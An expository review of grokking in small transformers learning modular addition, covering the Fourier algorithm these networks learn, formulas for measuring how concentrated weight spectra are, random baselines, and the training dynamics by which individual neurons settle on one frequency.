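# Sparsity and sharpening of neuron statistics as signs of learned structure in small transformers

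## The task, the learned algorithm, and two meanings of neuron frequency

Researchers measure sparsity and sharpening inside a neural network while it trains. Each neuron, the network's basic unit, produces one number for each input, and statistics over many neurons and inputs can show whether a response depends on a few components or on nearly all of them. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers, scaled-down versions of the networks behind language models, that learn the arithmetic of remainders. These networks often memorise their training examples first and find a general method much later. During that change, each neuron's response narrows to a single wave pattern, the weights (the numbers adjusted in training) concentrate on a few such patterns, and the share of neurons that switch on also changes. The question is how far these statistics can show that a network has moved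 from memorising to computing.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the late change its name. They trained two-layer transformers to fill in the table of an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. They used a random part of the table for training and the rest for testing. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn any relation between numbers, such as 12 coming after 11, from the equations.

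In their most striking run, on division with half the table for training, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimisation steps, but accuracy on the unseen half barely moved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to catch up. The delay was very sensitive to the amount of training data. For one operation, the composition of permutations of five objects, when the network had 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, more than halved the data the networks needed compared with most other interventions. When the team plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay along a loop, an early hint of what the networks had learned.

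How widely grokking occurs is less clear. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), it appears almost exclusively in closed tasks of this kind, though general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings apply to training large language models.

### The network that researchers took apart

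Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out in full what one grokked network computes. Its task was addition modulo P, with P = 113. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and they used 30% of them for training.

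The network is a one-layer transformer. An embedding matrix turns each input number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then carry information about a and b to the position where the network gives its answer. There, 512 neurons each take a weighted sum of what arrives and apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The output weights form a matrix, the neuron-logit map, that converts the 512 activations into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

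Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 epochs with AdamW, a standard optimiser, using a weight decay of 1 and the whole training set at every step. Training accuracy reached 100% early, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions). Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step division run, so grokking does not always require it.

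### The Fourier basis

Take any function on the numbers 0 to 112, for instance the strength with which one neuron responds to each possible input. It is a list of 113 values. The Fourier basis is a set of waves from which one can rebuild any such list by adding them up in the right amounts. A wave of frequency k goes through k full cycles over 113 steps:

cos(2πkx/113) and sin(2πkx/113).

A wave of frequency 14 therefore has a crest about every 8.07 numbers, and one of frequency 35 about every 3.23.

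Only frequencies 1 to 56 are needed, because at whole numbers the cosine of frequency 113 − k takes the same values as the cosine of frequency k, and the sine differs only in its sign. Together with a constant term, the 56 cosines and 56 sines make 113 waves for a list of 113 values. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) write out the basis for any odd prime p as one constant, (p − 1)/2 cosines and (p − 1)/2 sines, each scaled to length 1. Because the waves are at right angles to one another, multiplying a list by a wave entry by entry and adding up the results (a dot product) gives the amount of that wave in the list.

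A cosine and a sine of the same frequency combine into one wave with a sideways shift, so each frequency has a magnitude (how tall its wave is) and a phase (how far it has shifted). The magnitudes across all frequencies make up the spectrum. A list that follows a single cosine has one large magnitude in its spectrum, while a noisy list has many moderate ones.

### How the network adds

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds by rotation. At frequency k, each step is a turn through the angle w = 2πk/113. Turning through wa and then wb is the same as turning through w(a + b). The sum wraps around at 113 automatically, because 113 steps make a whole number of turns.

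First, the embedding matrix maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b, at only a few frequencies. Only six of the 56 available frequencies had a non-negligible size in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The next step combines the two inputs through two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

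sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Both need products of a quantity that depends on a with one that depends on b. A layer that only adds its inputs cannot compute these products, but attention heads can, because the share of attention that a head gives to a's position is a wave in a and b, and it multiplies the information that the head carries. Two of the four heads form products this way, each at a single frequency, and the other two mostly amplify the waves. The neurons compute the remaining products.

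Finally, the neuron-logit map compares the result with every candidate answer c, by a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can hold, so this step needs only multiplication by constants and addition. Each frequency requires two directions, and the neuron-logit map had about ten significant directions for five frequencies. The logit for c is then roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the key frequencies. With five fitted coefficients, that formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 113 × 113 × 113 (about 1.4 million) logits.

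When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and every cosine in the sum equals 1. A single frequency is enough in principle, since no other whole-number answer reaches 1, but the margin can be tiny. For 60 + 70, the correct answer is 17. The wave of frequency 14 gives the wrong answer 25 a score of 0.998, because it completes almost one full cycle over the 8 steps between them. The wave of frequency 35 completes nearly two and a half cycles over those steps and is close to a trough, at −0.990, so adding it removes the false peak. At an offset of 16, both waves are near a crest again (0.99 and 0.96), and a third wave is needed to lower the sum, such as that of frequency 52, which is negative there. With all five waves at equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer 8 places away scores about 1.4.

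A network with one frequency could widen its margin only by scaling up its weights, which weight decay penalises. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) gave this as the reason their network, with 24 neurons and a modulus of 67, settled on several frequencies (4, 5, 7 and 26). The choice of frequencies seems to be random. When Nanda and colleagues retrained their network from four other random starting points, it ended up with three or four key frequencies each time, but the frequencies differed between runs.

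### Why concentration suggests structure

A memorising solution stores the training answers one by one, and what it stores for one pair need not relate to what it stores for the next, so its weights are naturally irregular. In the extreme case, a set of weights responds to only one input, and its spectrum is perfectly flat, with the same magnitude at every frequency. Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) points out that random weights also have spread-out spectra, whereas periodic weights have sharply peaked ones. The structured solution of Nanda and colleagues has a peaked spectrum because it computes with five of 56 frequencies. An algorithm made of a few waves must therefore produce a concentrated spectrum, which chance and rote storage do not readily produce.

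We can test that reasoning by comparing networks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained very small models on addition modulo 7 or 10, with 42 models for each modulus. Some generalised and others only memorised. The paper computed the logit of the correct answer over the whole grid of inputs and measured how much of the logit's spectrum was at one frequency. At modulus 10, this share averaged 0.21 for the models that generalised and 0.06 for those that memorised. Its correlation with test accuracy was 0.65 at modulus 10 and 0.37 at modulus 7, where the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 0.61. The groups differ clearly on average, but the statistic is only a rough guide to whether a single model has generalised.

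There are reasons to doubt that spectra divide cleanly into flat and peaked. He and colleagues studied simpler networks without attention and found Fourier structure already in the memorising stage. Within each neuron, all the frequencies grow at different speeds, producing what they call a perturbed Fourier solution, which weight decay later prunes. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained similar networks on addition with so many wrong labels that accuracy was 0.40%. Idealised networks built from the dominant phases in the trained weights reached 95.8%. These results suggest that grokking sharpens a method that was present early on, and that a spectrum can contain most of the right algorithm while the network still gives wrong answers.

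Pearce and colleagues also found a network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising while its embeddings stayed periodic. They report that some other networks generalise with less circular representations. Concentration is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for generalisation. It is a reason to look for structure, but determining whether the network relies on that structure requires intervening on the network.

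### Two meanings of a neuron's frequency

So far, "frequency" has meant the wave that a neuron responds to. In the 2023 network, 433 of the 512 neurons each had more than 85% of the variance in their activations explained by a single frequency, which was frequency 14 for 44 of them. For most neurons in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the strongest frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the neuron's input and over 98% of the variance in its output weights, and the two frequencies were almost always the same. Researchers can therefore group neurons by frequency and count the neurons in each group, which gives the neuron-frequency distribution.

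Research on language models uses nearly the same phrase for something else. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "neuron activation frequency" to mean how often a neuron gives a non-zero output over a body of text. Many neurons never fired, including more than 70% of the neurons in some layers of a model with 66 billion parameters. The matching statistic for a whole network is firing sparsity, the share of activations that are zero or below a threshold, regardless of which wave the neurons follow.

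Both statistics change during grokking, but neither determines the other. Suppose a neuron receives the wave cos(2πkx/113) and its ReLU passes only the positive part. Because 113 is prime, changing k only reorders the same 113 values, so a neuron that moved from frequency 14 to frequency 35 would fire on exactly as many inputs as before. Adding a constant to the wave can make the neuron fire on more or fewer inputs, but it changes only the constant term of the wave's spectrum, so the tuned frequency stays the same.

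The two statistics also changed differently during training. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), the percentage of inactive neurons fell quickly while the network memorised and rose again in later epochs. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the concentration of the weight spectra stayed roughly flat during memorisation and climbed steeply only later. The comparison is loose because the networks were different, but anyone using one statistic as a stand-in for the other would have misjudged the memorising stage.

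### Progress measures

Researchers are interested in such statistics largely because they hope the statistics will change before the network's behaviour does. They use the term progress measure for a number computed inside the network that tracks the growth of a mechanism while accuracy still looks flat. Boaz Barak, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues introduced the idea in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They studied sparse parity, a task in which the network receives a string of bits and must learn to tell whether a few particular positions, which it has to discover, contain an odd number of 1s. They defined a progress measure as a single number, calculated from the weights, that predicts how long the network still needs to succeed. They proved that training would amplify a certain mechanism and chose their measure with that mechanism in mind.

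Nanda and colleagues first worked out the algorithm in the trained network, then measured how much of it existed at each earlier point in training. One of their measures, restricted loss, is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain in its logits. Calculating it requires knowing the key frequencies, which differ from run to run, so it can be computed only after training. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all demonstrations of early warning so far have likewise looked back over saved copies of a network. Measuring how concentrated a spectrum is requires the right basis but no knowledge of which frequencies will become key, so a researcher can do it while the network is still training.

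## Measuring how concentrated a spectrum is

A researcher has to reduce each spectrum to one number to track how it sharpens over thousands of training steps. Several formulas do this, and they can produce very different scores for the same weights.

### From a weight matrix to a spectrum

In the 2023 network, each of the embedding matrix's 128 rows is a list of 113 values, one per input number. Nanda and colleagues compute each row's spectrum with the discrete Fourier transform, which finds the amount of each wave in a list. They then take the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) over the rows, which gives one number for each of the 56 frequencies. For the neuron-logit map, they run the transform along the 113 possible answers and take the norm over the 512 neurons. They identify the key frequencies from this second spectrum.

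Many papers use the squared norm instead and call it the energy at a frequency. If every wave in the basis has norm 1, the energies of all the frequencies and the constant term add up to the sum of the squared weights. A frequency's share of the energy is then its share of the sum that weight decay pushes down.

### Four formulas

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally people share wealth. Sort the N norms from the smallest, c(1), to the largest, c(N), and call their sum S. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, define the coefficient as

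Gini = 1 − 2 × Σ [c(k) / S] × [(N − k + ½) / N], summed over k from 1 to N.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 − 1/N when one of the N entries holds the whole total, or about 0.98 for 56 frequencies. If the entries take only two values, a few high and many low, the coefficient is the high entries' share of the total minus their share of the list.

The inverse participation ratio comes from the physics of localisation, the study of waves that stay confined to a small region. *Grokking modular arithmetic* applied it to the weights of each neuron:

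IPR = Σ c(k)⁴ / (Σ c(k)²)².

If a spectrum has K equal entries and the rest are zero, its inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1/K, so the reciprocal works as a count of the frequencies in use. The IPR ranges from 1/N for a flat spectrum with N entries to 1 for a single spike. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) compute the IPR for three lists of weights per neuron, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output, and average the three values.

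The top-5 energy share is the energy at the five strongest frequencies divided by the total energy. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses it to compare architectures. The share ranges from 5/N, where N is the number of frequencies, to 100%, and every spectrum with non-zero energy at five or fewer frequencies scores 100%.

Fourier Frequency Density, from Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, counts the frequencies that come near the strongest one. It treats cosines and sines separately. If μ(k) and ν(k) are the cosine and sine parts at frequency k, and M is the number of frequencies, then

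FFD = (1 / 2M) × Σ ( [‖μ(k)‖ / max‖μ‖ > 0.5] + [‖ν(k)‖ / max‖ν‖ > 0.5] ),

where a bracket equals 1 if the inequality inside it holds and 0 if it does not. Unlike the other three, this number falls as a spectrum sharpens, from 1 for a flat spectrum to 1/M for a single frequency.

### One spectrum, four scores

If a matrix has a norm of 1 at five frequencies and 0 at the other 51, its Gini coefficient is 1 − 5/56 ≈ 0.91, because the five nonzero norms hold the whole total and are 5/56 of the list. Its IPR is 5/25 = 0.20, and its top-5 share is 100%.

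Raising the other 51 norms to 0.1 adds a faint background. The sum of the norms rises from 5 to 10.1, and the five peaks make up only 49.5% of it. The Gini coefficient drops to 0.495 − 0.089 = 0.41. The sum of the squares rises only from 5 to 5.51, so the top-5 share is still 91% and the IPR is 0.165. The table adds the two extremes and a case with a much higher background. It assumes that the cosine and sine parts are equally large at each frequency.

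| Norms at 56 frequencies | Gini of norms | IPR | Top-5 energy share | Fourier Frequency Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0 | 0.018 | 8.9% | 1 |
| Five at 1, the rest at 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.027 | 29% | 0.089 |
| Five at 1, the rest at 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.165 | 91% | 0.089 |
| Five at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.089 |
| One at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 100% | 0.018 |

The background strongly affects the Gini coefficient of the norms but hardly affects the top-5 share of the energies, mostly because squaring the norms to get energies turns a tenth into a hundredth. A Gini coefficient of the energies would fall only from 0.91 to 0.82, while a top-5 share of the norms would fall from 100% to 50%.

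This matters for grokking because a memorising solution typically leaves a thin spread over many frequencies. Removing that spread would more than double the Gini coefficient of the norms in the example, even though the five peaks would not have grown. An energy share is better for finding when the peaks appeared, and the Gini coefficient is better for finding when the spread disappeared.

Fourier Frequency Density stays at 0.089 until the background reaches half the height of the peaks, then jumps to 1. It also uses separate maxima for cosines and sines. If a matrix uses almost pure cosines, its sine parts are noise, and many of them can pass a threshold set by their own largest value. Furuta and colleagues therefore report a companion measure, the Fourier Coefficient Ratio, which divides the smaller of the two parts by the larger at each frequency and averages the results. A low value means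 that cosines or sines dominate.

The top-5 share is also limited because it fixes the number of frequencies in advance. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, a transformer's embedding had 98.5% of its energy at five frequencies, while two simpler networks without attention had 74.7% and 75.6%. Seven equal peaks on an empty background would score 71%, and so could five peaks on a moderate background. The lower figures may therefore reflect more frequencies in use or less thorough sharpening, and the top-5 share alone cannot show which.

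### What a measure of sparsity should do

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six requirements, four of which come from economists' work on unequal incomes. The requirements treat each entry in a list as one person's wealth. The score should fall when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one without making the poorer person the richer of the two (Robin Hood), and when everyone receives the same extra sum (Rising Tide). It should stay the same when everyone's wealth is multiplied by the same factor (Scaling) or when an identical copy of the population is added (Cloning). It should rise as one person becomes ever richer (Bill Gates) and when people who own nothing join the population (Babies).

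Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria. The IPR, listed as κ4, met Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates but failed the other three. How much those failures matter depends on what the entries are.

Their counterexample for Robin Hood changes the list 0.3, 1, 2 into 0.31, 0.99, 2. The second list is slightly more equal, but its IPR is higher (0.659 against 0.656). This happens because the example transfers amplitude, while the IPR is the sum of the squared energy shares. Transferring energy from a strong frequency to a weaker one always lowers the IPR, so the failure is minor for spectra, where energies add up to a meaningful total.

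The IPR fails the Babies criterion because adding empty frequencies does not change it, but this can be useful. Five equal peaks have an IPR of 0.20 whatever the modulus. Their Gini coefficient is 0.91 for modulus 113, which has 56 frequencies, but 0.55 for modulus 23, which has 11. Gini coefficients from networks with different moduli are therefore not directly comparable.

Hurley and Rickard's more serious complaint about the IPR is that when they raised the proportion of zeros in lists of ones and zeros, it barely moved until the lists were very sparse, then rose sharply. In a spectrum of 56 frequencies, going from 56 equal peaks to 28 raises the IPR from 0.018 to 0.036 and the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.5. Going from two peaks to one raises the IPR from 0.5 to 1 and the Gini coefficient only from 0.96 to 0.98. The IPR therefore suits the last stage of sharpening, when a neuron settles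 on one frequency. It would be a poor detector of the first stage, so a flat IPR curve early in training is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

### Choices that change the number

Papers may apply the same formula to different lists. The difference is clearest for a neuron whose weights follow one perfect wave. If the cosine and sine parts of each frequency form a single entry, the neuron's IPR is 1, the value that *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives for the exact solution. If they are separate entries, a wave with phase φ has an IPR of cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ, which is 1 when the wave is a pure cosine and 1/2 when the two parts are equal. He et al. use separate entries. They also found that the phases in their networks were spread almost evenly. With evenly spread phases, a network of perfect neurons would have an average IPR of 0.75.

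The same ambiguity affects how results are interpreted. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) found an average IPR of 0.43 in networks that had grokked and 0.53 in networks that had generalised without a delay. They took values of about 1/2 to mean that each neuron mostly carries the cosine and sine of one frequency. That holds if the two parts are about equal in every neuron. If the phases are evenly spread, 0.43 would instead suggest that a good deal of energy lies at other frequencies.

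Counting k and 113 − k as two frequencies has a similar effect. Each peak then appears twice, which halves the IPR but leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, in line with the Cloning requirement. It also makes a list of the strongest entries misleading. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) computes the energy at all 113 indices, from 0 to 112, and reports the six largest. Because the entries come in pairs, these six represent only three or four different frequencies.

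That paper also reports how much of the energy lies outside index 0, the constant term. Whether to include the constant is another choice that can greatly affect the results. In the example, adding a constant as strong as each of the five peaks would lower the IPR from 0.20 to 0.17 and the top-5 share from 100% to 83%. The constant doesn't show which wave a neuron follows, so excluding it makes sense for measuring tuning, as long as the paper says so.

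A neuron can also score below 1 because its wave is not smooth. In networks without attention, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* found input weights that almost perfectly followed square waves, which switch between a high and a low value. A square wave is the sum of a main wave and fainter ones at odd multiples of its frequency. The main wave holds about 81% of the energy, and the IPR is about 0.67 even when the cosine and sine at each frequency are counted together. The paper instead scores each neuron by dividing the size of its strongest component by the average size of all components except the constant. For the five peaks in the example, this ratio is 11.2 on an empty background and 5.5 on the faint one.

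The result also depends on which matrix is measured. The 2023 network's embedding had one more significant frequency than its neuron-logit map, so even if the peaks were equal and all other frequencies were zero, their Gini coefficients would be 0.89 and 0.91 respectively. The gap can be much wider. Furuta and colleagues found that transformers with a frozen random embedding could still grok addition, subtraction and multiplication. The embedding's spectrum stayed unsharpened, so only the later layers could show any concentration.

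Taking the norm over all neurons can hide concentration in the same way. In the networks of He and colleagues, with modulus 23 and 512 neurons, each neuron had a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11. Because the neurons had similar magnitudes, a spectrum summed over them would look fairly flat and have a low Gini coefficient, even though every neuron was sharply tuned. Averaging a per-neuron measure can instead hide differences between neurons, since a mean IPR of 0.5 can describe neurons that are all half sharpened or a mixture of sharp and flat ones. Doshi and colleagues plotted the whole distribution and found two separate groups of neurons, one with high IPR and one with low, in networks that had memorised wrong labels while also learning the rule.

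### Baselines and normalisation

These scores mean little unless they are compared with the values that random weights would give. Random weights have a flat spectrum on average, but the spectrum of any single neuron is uneven. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, their cosine and sine parts are also independent normal draws. The energy of a 128-row embedding at one frequency is then a sum of 256 squared draws, and its standard deviation is only about 9% of its mean. For one neuron's list of 113 weights, the energy at one frequency is a sum of two squared draws, and its standard deviation is as large as its mean.

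The expected scores, worked out from that assumption for 56 frequencies, are as follows.

| Statistic | Untrained embedding matrix | One untrained neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Gini of norms | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Gini of energies | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| IPR | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Top-5 energy share | 10% | 30% |
| Strongest norm divided by mean norm | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Fourier Frequency Density | 1 | about 0.2 |

A Gini coefficient of 0.41 is far above chance for the norms of a whole embedding, but below chance for the energies of a single neuron. In an average untrained neuron, the strongest frequency already holds about 8% of the energy, more than four times an equal share. Anyone who picks out each neuron's strongest frequency and reports its strength needs to subtract this selection effect.

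A trained network measured in an unsuitable basis gives a second baseline. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed a transformer that had learned modular multiplication, a task the ordinary Fourier basis does not suit. In that basis the embedding's Gini coefficient was 0.071, close to the untrained values above. In a basis suited to multiplication, the same weights scored 0.579, with four peaks. Four equal peaks on an empty background would score 0.93, but a uniform background at only 4% of the peak height would lower that to 0.579, so the score is compatible with very clean peaks.

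The exact solution is a natural upper reference for the IPR. *Grokking modular arithmetic* plots the IPR of its hand-derived weights as a line, and the network's IPR stays below that line even after training. The paper attributes the gap to remaining noise, which more data and longer training reduced.

All four relative measures also ignore overall scale, and a baseline does not fix this. When weight decay shrinks the background, the peaks' share of the total rises even if the peaks do not grow. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) therefore reports both an energy and its share of the total. It takes a network's internal activations for all pairs of inputs, isolates the part that depends only on the sum a + b, and divides that part's energy by the total energy excluding the constant. A rise in the share counts as growth only if the part's energy also rises.

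As a control, the paper repeats the calculation for the part that depends only on the difference a − b, using the same denominator. The sum and difference parts each contain 112 independent waves for modulus 113, so each part would hold about 0.9% of the energy in random activations. If training raised both shares equally, the rise would reflect a general loss of noise or a general tendency toward periodic functions. A rise in the sum's share alone is evidence of structure specific to addition.

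## How a single neuron settles on one frequency

A weight matrix's spectrum can be concentrated on a few frequencies even if each neuron mixes several of them. But in the 2023 transformer, most neurons respond to one frequency each. Nanda and colleagues showed this from the neurons' activations, and later work on simpler networks explains how training produces it.

### Fitting one frequency to a neuron

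A neuron's activations on all 12,769 pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 grid. Nanda and colleagues approximated this grid with a polynomial of degree 2 in cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 for a single frequency k. The polynomial can contain a constant, the four waves and products of two waves. It needs the products to represent cos(w(a + b)), which equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). They measured the fit by the variance explained, which is 1 minus the variance of the error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 100% for an exact fit and 0% for a fit no better than the neuron's average. The neuron's frequency is the one with the best fit.

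Of the 512 neurons, 433 (84.6%) scored above 85% on this measure. Even a perfectly tuned neuron would fall short of 100%, because the ReLU cuts off the bottom of its wave, which adds faint extra frequencies. If a neuron receives cos(wa) + cos(wb) and passes only the positive part, the single waves account for about 74% of its variance and the products of a wave in a with a wave in b for another 22%, or 96% in total. Including squares such as cos²(wa) would bring the total to about 99%. The 85% threshold therefore allows only a little impurity.

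In the same example, cos(w(a + b)), the only term that depends on the sum alone, accounts for just 11% of the variance. The fit therefore measures how narrowly a neuron is tuned, not how much of its response helps with the answer.

Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the unexplained variance mattered. They replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the fitted polynomials and left the other 79 neurons unchanged. The loss rose by 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change. The neurons' output weights matched their activations. For the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14, the only sizeable components in the neuron-logit map were the sine and cosine of frequency 14.

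### The competition inside a neuron

He and colleagues worked out how a neuron reaches this state in a network without attention. Each neuron has one input weight for every number. It adds the weights for x and y, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by one output weight for every possible answer. With modulus 23, the input weights and output weights each form a list of 23 values. Both lists start out random, so each mixes all 11 frequencies. After training, each list is close to a single wave, and both have the same frequency.

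The phases of the two waves also end up linked. Suppose the input weights follow cos(wx + φ) and the activation function squares its input, which makes the algebra easier than a ReLU does. The square of cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) contains the term

cos(w(x + y) + 2φ).

If the output weights follow cos(wj + ψ), the neuron raises the score of the right answer, j = x + y, most when the phase mismatch D = 2φ − ψ is zero. At D = 180°, the neuron lowers that score. In the trained network, all 512 neurons had a mismatch close to zero.

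Early in training, each frequency within a neuron follows its own three equations. Let α be the size of its input wave, β the size of its output wave and p the modulus:

rate of change of α = 2p × αβ × cos D

rate of change of β = p × α² × cos D

rate of change of D = −p × (4β + α²/β) × sin D

(The paper prints a minus sign between 4β and α²/β, but its separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus.) Under the first two equations, both waves grow when the mismatch is below 90° and shrink when it is above. Under the third, the mismatch always moves towards zero unless it is exactly 180°. Larger waves also grow and align faster.

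The table shows what the equations give for three frequencies in one neuron, all starting at the same size in both layers. Each entry is the output wave's size as a multiple of its starting size, except in the last row, which gives the leading frequency's share of the three output waves' energy. That share starts at 33%.

| Starting mismatch | When the leader has doubled | When it has grown tenfold | When it has grown fiftyfold |
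|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 60° | 1.7 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 120° | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Leader's share of energy | 49% | 77% | 97% |

The wave that starts at 120° shrinks slightly until its phase has turned far enough for it to grow. The leading wave pulls ahead late and then very quickly. It takes 59% of the time covered by the table to double in size, but only about 6% to grow from ten to fifty times its starting size.

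He and colleagues call this a lottery because the random starting weights determine each frequency's chance of winning. In their plain-language account, they follow one neuron in which frequency 7 had the smallest mismatch of the 11 frequencies. Its output wave pulled away from the others after about step 1,000. With random phases, the smallest of 11 mismatches averages 15°, and the smallest of 56 averages about 3°, so with a larger modulus, at least one frequency nearly always starts with a small mismatch.

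Starting size matters too, and probably more than the table suggests. In the equations, making both waves c times larger makes everything happen c times faster. A frequency with a 60° mismatch that starts 8% larger in both layers would therefore outgrow the one with a 20° mismatch. With random weights, starting sizes vary far more than 8%, since their standard deviation is about half their mean. When He and colleagues trained from a range of starting sizes and mismatches, the frequencies that had grown most after 10,000 steps had started large and well aligned.

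### What the proofs cover

The proof that a neuron settles on the frequency with the smallest mismatch assumes that the network trains on the whole addition table, uses the square as its activation function, and starts with very small weights, and that all frequencies within a neuron start at the same size. Because of this last assumption, the proof does not cover the advantage of a larger starting size. That advantage is an observation in this work, although it follows from the approximate equations.

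Small weights are needed to keep the neurons independent. The network then gives each of the p answers a probability of nearly 1/p whatever the input, so the gradient for one neuron depends only on that neuron's own weights. The whole table is needed to keep the frequencies independent, because two waves of different frequencies are orthogonal only when summed over every number. Under these conditions, with high probability, the winning frequency dominates after a time proportional to (log p)/(p × the starting size of the weights), leaving out smaller factors.

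Practical networks use ReLU, for which the evidence is mostly experimental. He et al. started each neuron with a single frequency and trained with ReLU. The phases aligned and the main wave grew much as they had with the square activation, but small amounts leaked to multiples of the main frequency. The input weights gained components at three and five times that frequency, and the output weights at two and three times. For ReLU, they proved only that the push towards the r-th multiple in a single gradient step falls roughly as 1/r². The leak is not always small. In the square waves described earlier, the component at three times the main frequency is a third as tall as the main wave.

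A test on the trained network supports using the square as a stand-in for ReLU. He and colleagues replaced the activation function without retraining the network. With the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential function, the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and with evenly spread phases the contributions from x cancel across neurons. This leaves the even part, which has the same value for x and −x, and the square is the simplest function of that kind.

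However, the square activation used in the proof is a poor choice in practice because it often makes training unstable. A few neurons that start out well aligned grow much faster than the rest and come to dominate the output.

The proof also does not cover transformers. In He and colleagues' network, each neuron has its own input weights, so frequencies compete independently in each neuron. In a transformer, all neurons share one embedding matrix, so none can use a frequency missing from it. Frequencies may still compete within each neuron, but not independently of the other neurons.

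### Why waves emerge at all

Because He and colleagues write the weights as waves from the start, their equations show which wave grows, but not why training favours waves over other patterns. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data.

Their network also has no attention, but it has separate input weights for a and b. While all weights are small, the main part of the gradient depends on the training data through a few conditional probabilities, which they call probability signatures. One signature, the probability of each answer given a, contributes nothing because every answer in the addition table is equally likely for every a. The joint probability of b and the answer, given a, is the signature that matters. For a fixed a, the answer is always b moved a places around the circle of numbers, so this signature is a shift, an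 operation that moves every entry of a list a places along.

A shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency and size, with a different phase. Other patterns lack this property. For example, shifting a list with a single spike at 3 by a moves the spike to 3 + a, so the new list doesn't overlap the original. In complex form, waves are eigenvectors of every shift, meaning that each shift only multiplies them by a number. If we write the weights as sums of waves, the gradient equations split into separate groups, one for each frequency. Within a group, the wave in each of the three weight lists grows in proportion to the product of the waves in the other two.

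This growth comes from the curvature of the activation function at zero. Tanh has no curvature there, and Wang and colleagues found that networks using it generalised poorly, while networks using the square or ReLU generalised well. The swap test by He and colleagues points to the same property. The derivation does not strictly apply to ReLU, which has a corner at zero instead of smooth curvature. Wang and colleagues used GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, for most experiments.

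The derivation also makes predictions for other operations. Wang and colleagues tried XOR, which compares the binary digits of two numbers, on the numbers 0 to 63. The eigenvectors shared by its signatures are 64 lists known as the Hadamard basis, in which every entry is one of two values, one positive and one negative. During training, neurons that concentrated on just one of these lists appeared and grew. This is good evidence for the explanation because the prediction came from the operation's table, not from inspecting a trained network.

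In a second check, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 7 and ran their simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of these the equations gave the same frequency as real training. Guessing would be right a third of the time, since modulus 7 has three frequencies, but the result covers only about 25 neurons in a tiny network. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

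### What weight decay removes

Weight decay does not by itself favor waves, because the energies in a spectrum add up to the same sum of squares as the weights themselves. A penalty on the sum of absolute values favors lists with a few large entries and many zeros, which are the opposite of a wave. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with this penalty, at three strengths, their transformer never grokked. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, it grokked in all three runs at two settings. They suggest that weight decay and dropout both encourage a network to spread its computation out, as the Fourier algorithm requires.

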